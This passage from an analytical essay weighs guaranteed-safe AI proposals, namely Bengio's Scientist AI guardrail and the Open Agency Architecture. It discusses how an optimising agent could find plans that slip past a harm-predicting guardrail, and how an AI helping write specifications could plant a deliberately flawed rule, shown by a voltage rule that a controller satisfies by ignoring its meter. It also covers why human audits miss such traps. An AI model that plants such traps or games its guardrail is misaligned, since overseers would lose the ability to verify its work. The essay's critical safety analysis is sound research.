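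The same guardrail could judge the actions of a different AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed blocking any action whose estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold. The guardrail would also reject questions that start from a nearly impossible premise, because the probability of harm given an impossible event is undefined.

In the DNA synthesiser example, people would describe the harm in ordinary language instead of writing a formal model of a new virus in the human body. The Predictor would weigh the possible meanings of that description. Having learned from the biological literature, it might flag a dangerous sequence that is on no list. If the evidence were thin, an honest Predictor would report its uncertainty, and a cautious threshold would block the order.

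This avoids most of the cost that the three plans struggle with, but it gives up the certificate. No small program can check that the Predictor's estimate is right. Bengio and colleagues offer an argument about training instead. In simplified form, they prove that

probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

Here R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any given level of error before training starts, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. With invented values of one in a billion for R and 1,000 for C, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a dangerous Predictor would have to make many coordinated mistakes that all serve the same harmful plan, and that C is modest because training never rewards such a plan. The theorem follows from these two claims in a few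 lines, so its value depends on them, and nobody has measured R or C for a real system.

The guardrail limits how much each answer may add to the risk of harm, but many small additions can still produce a large risk. It measures harm in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of harm. If the limit is 0.01 per answer, 1,000 answers that each add just under 0.01 could together multiply the odds of harm by about 20,000, which would turn a risk of 1 in 10,000 into about two in three. Bengio and colleagues recognise this and separately assume that the total added by all the answers stays within a second limit, which they say the rule for single answers does not guarantee.

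Scientist AI is a research proposal supported by a mathematical argument. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and proposes experiments to test them. The step that separates claims from facts exists only as a list of requirements. The argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or larger agents built around the Predictor, and LawZero is still researching such agents.

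The most serious objection is that the problem of defining harm returns when the guardrail has to check a powerful agent. Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition able to withstand optimisation would "arguably already solve the alignment problem". They reply that theirs need not be perfect, because it affects only the guardrail and never the Predictor's training. This is a good answer for a Predictor that only answers questions, but it is weaker for an agent that searches through thousands of plans for one the guardrail will pass, because that search tends to find plans whose harm the Predictor underestimates. Critics raised the same objection to the Open Agency Architecture's world model, and the safety theorem does not address it.

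The guardrail would also still need validation. To be 95% confident that the actions it approves cause harm less than once in 10,000 times, people would have to observe about 30,000 approved actions without seeing any harm. This method is unsuitable for catastrophic harms, because people would discover a flaw only after a catastrophe had happened.

The forum post *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* makes the broader objection that the system would suffer the same alignment failures as AI agents. Other critics think Scientist AI will come too late, because competing with the leading AI companies is expensive and their models improve quickly. Bengio thinks agents built this way might be more capable than current ones because they would reason better, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed him. If he is right, companies would have a commercial reason to adopt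 the method, but there is no product yet for them to compare with current agents.

### Does the danger arrive before the help?

An AI that can write an accurate formal model of the world must understand the world well enough to plan in it. An AI capable of the modeling that the Open Agency Architecture needs may therefore already pose the danger that the plan is meant to prevent.

Dalrymple and colleagues have a convincing answer for proofs, which is to use an AI that deals only with mathematics and computer science. It could become an excellent prover without learning enough about the outside world to be dangerous. AlphaProof was a specialised system of roughly this kind. However, the strongest results of 2026 came from general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra, so developers have not limited their best provers to mathematics and computer science.

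Developers can limit a prover to mathematics, but an AI that writes models has to study the dangers it is modelling. To specify which DNA sequences would harm people, it has to know what makes a sequence harmful, which a terrorist would also want to know. To specify manipulation, it has to understand how people can be manipulated.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that an AI able to endanger humanity would show that accurate world models are possible. If they are right, that still doesn't help with timing, because the accurate model and the dangerous AI would become possible at about the same time. The plan would then depend on whoever has such an AI using it for modelling while everyone else holds back.

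The objection has almost no force for a firewall, since AI can already draft software specifications and people can check short ones. It has moderate force for a power grid, because engineers have known the physics for generations and the AI mostly has to write it down. For a model broad enough to guide an AI that ends the acute risk period, I see no good reply to the objection that does not involve companies slowing down.

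An AI capable enough to help write specifications might also write a wrong one on purpose. Suppose that, for the street with the charging cars, it drafts a rule requiring the voltage to be at least 216 whenever the controller has an up-to-date meter reading. The condition looks like a sensible allowance for broken meters, but a controller that stops reading its meter satisfies the rule however low the voltage falls. A proof checker would correctly accept a proof that this controller satisfies the rule.

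The plans offer three defences: assistants of limited ability, human audit and version control. A comment on *Constructability* gives a reason to doubt that the 2024 gatekeeper's limit of roughly human ability is enough. It cites the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers compete to write innocent-looking code that does something malicious. Limiting the assistant's ability makes deception harder, but authors of human ability can already hide things from human readers.

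Human audit would cost less than it sounds, but the auditors would miss mistakes. If a world model runs to 100 million lines, Segerie and Gédéon's figure for the macOS operating system, and three experts each read every line at 100 lines an hour, the audit would take about 1,700 person-years and cost some $330 million, far less than the Large Hadron Collider. If one line in 10,000 contains a mistake and each reader independently overlooks a fifth of the mistakes, about 80 of the 10,000 mistakes get past all three. The true number would be higher because readers with the same training will overlook many of the same mistakes, and an AI that searches for gaps needs to find only one.

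If one rule turns out to be a trap, version control lets people find and remove everything else the same assistant wrote. Ammann also wants the new tools to keep failed attempts and abandoned branches, which would let auditors see what an assistant tried before it settled on a draft. Neither would detect the trap. In ARIA's cybersecurity projects, a red team has a week to look for traps, and the builders can then repair the specification and try again. With a policy released to protect the whole world, people might discover the trap only when the AI used it.
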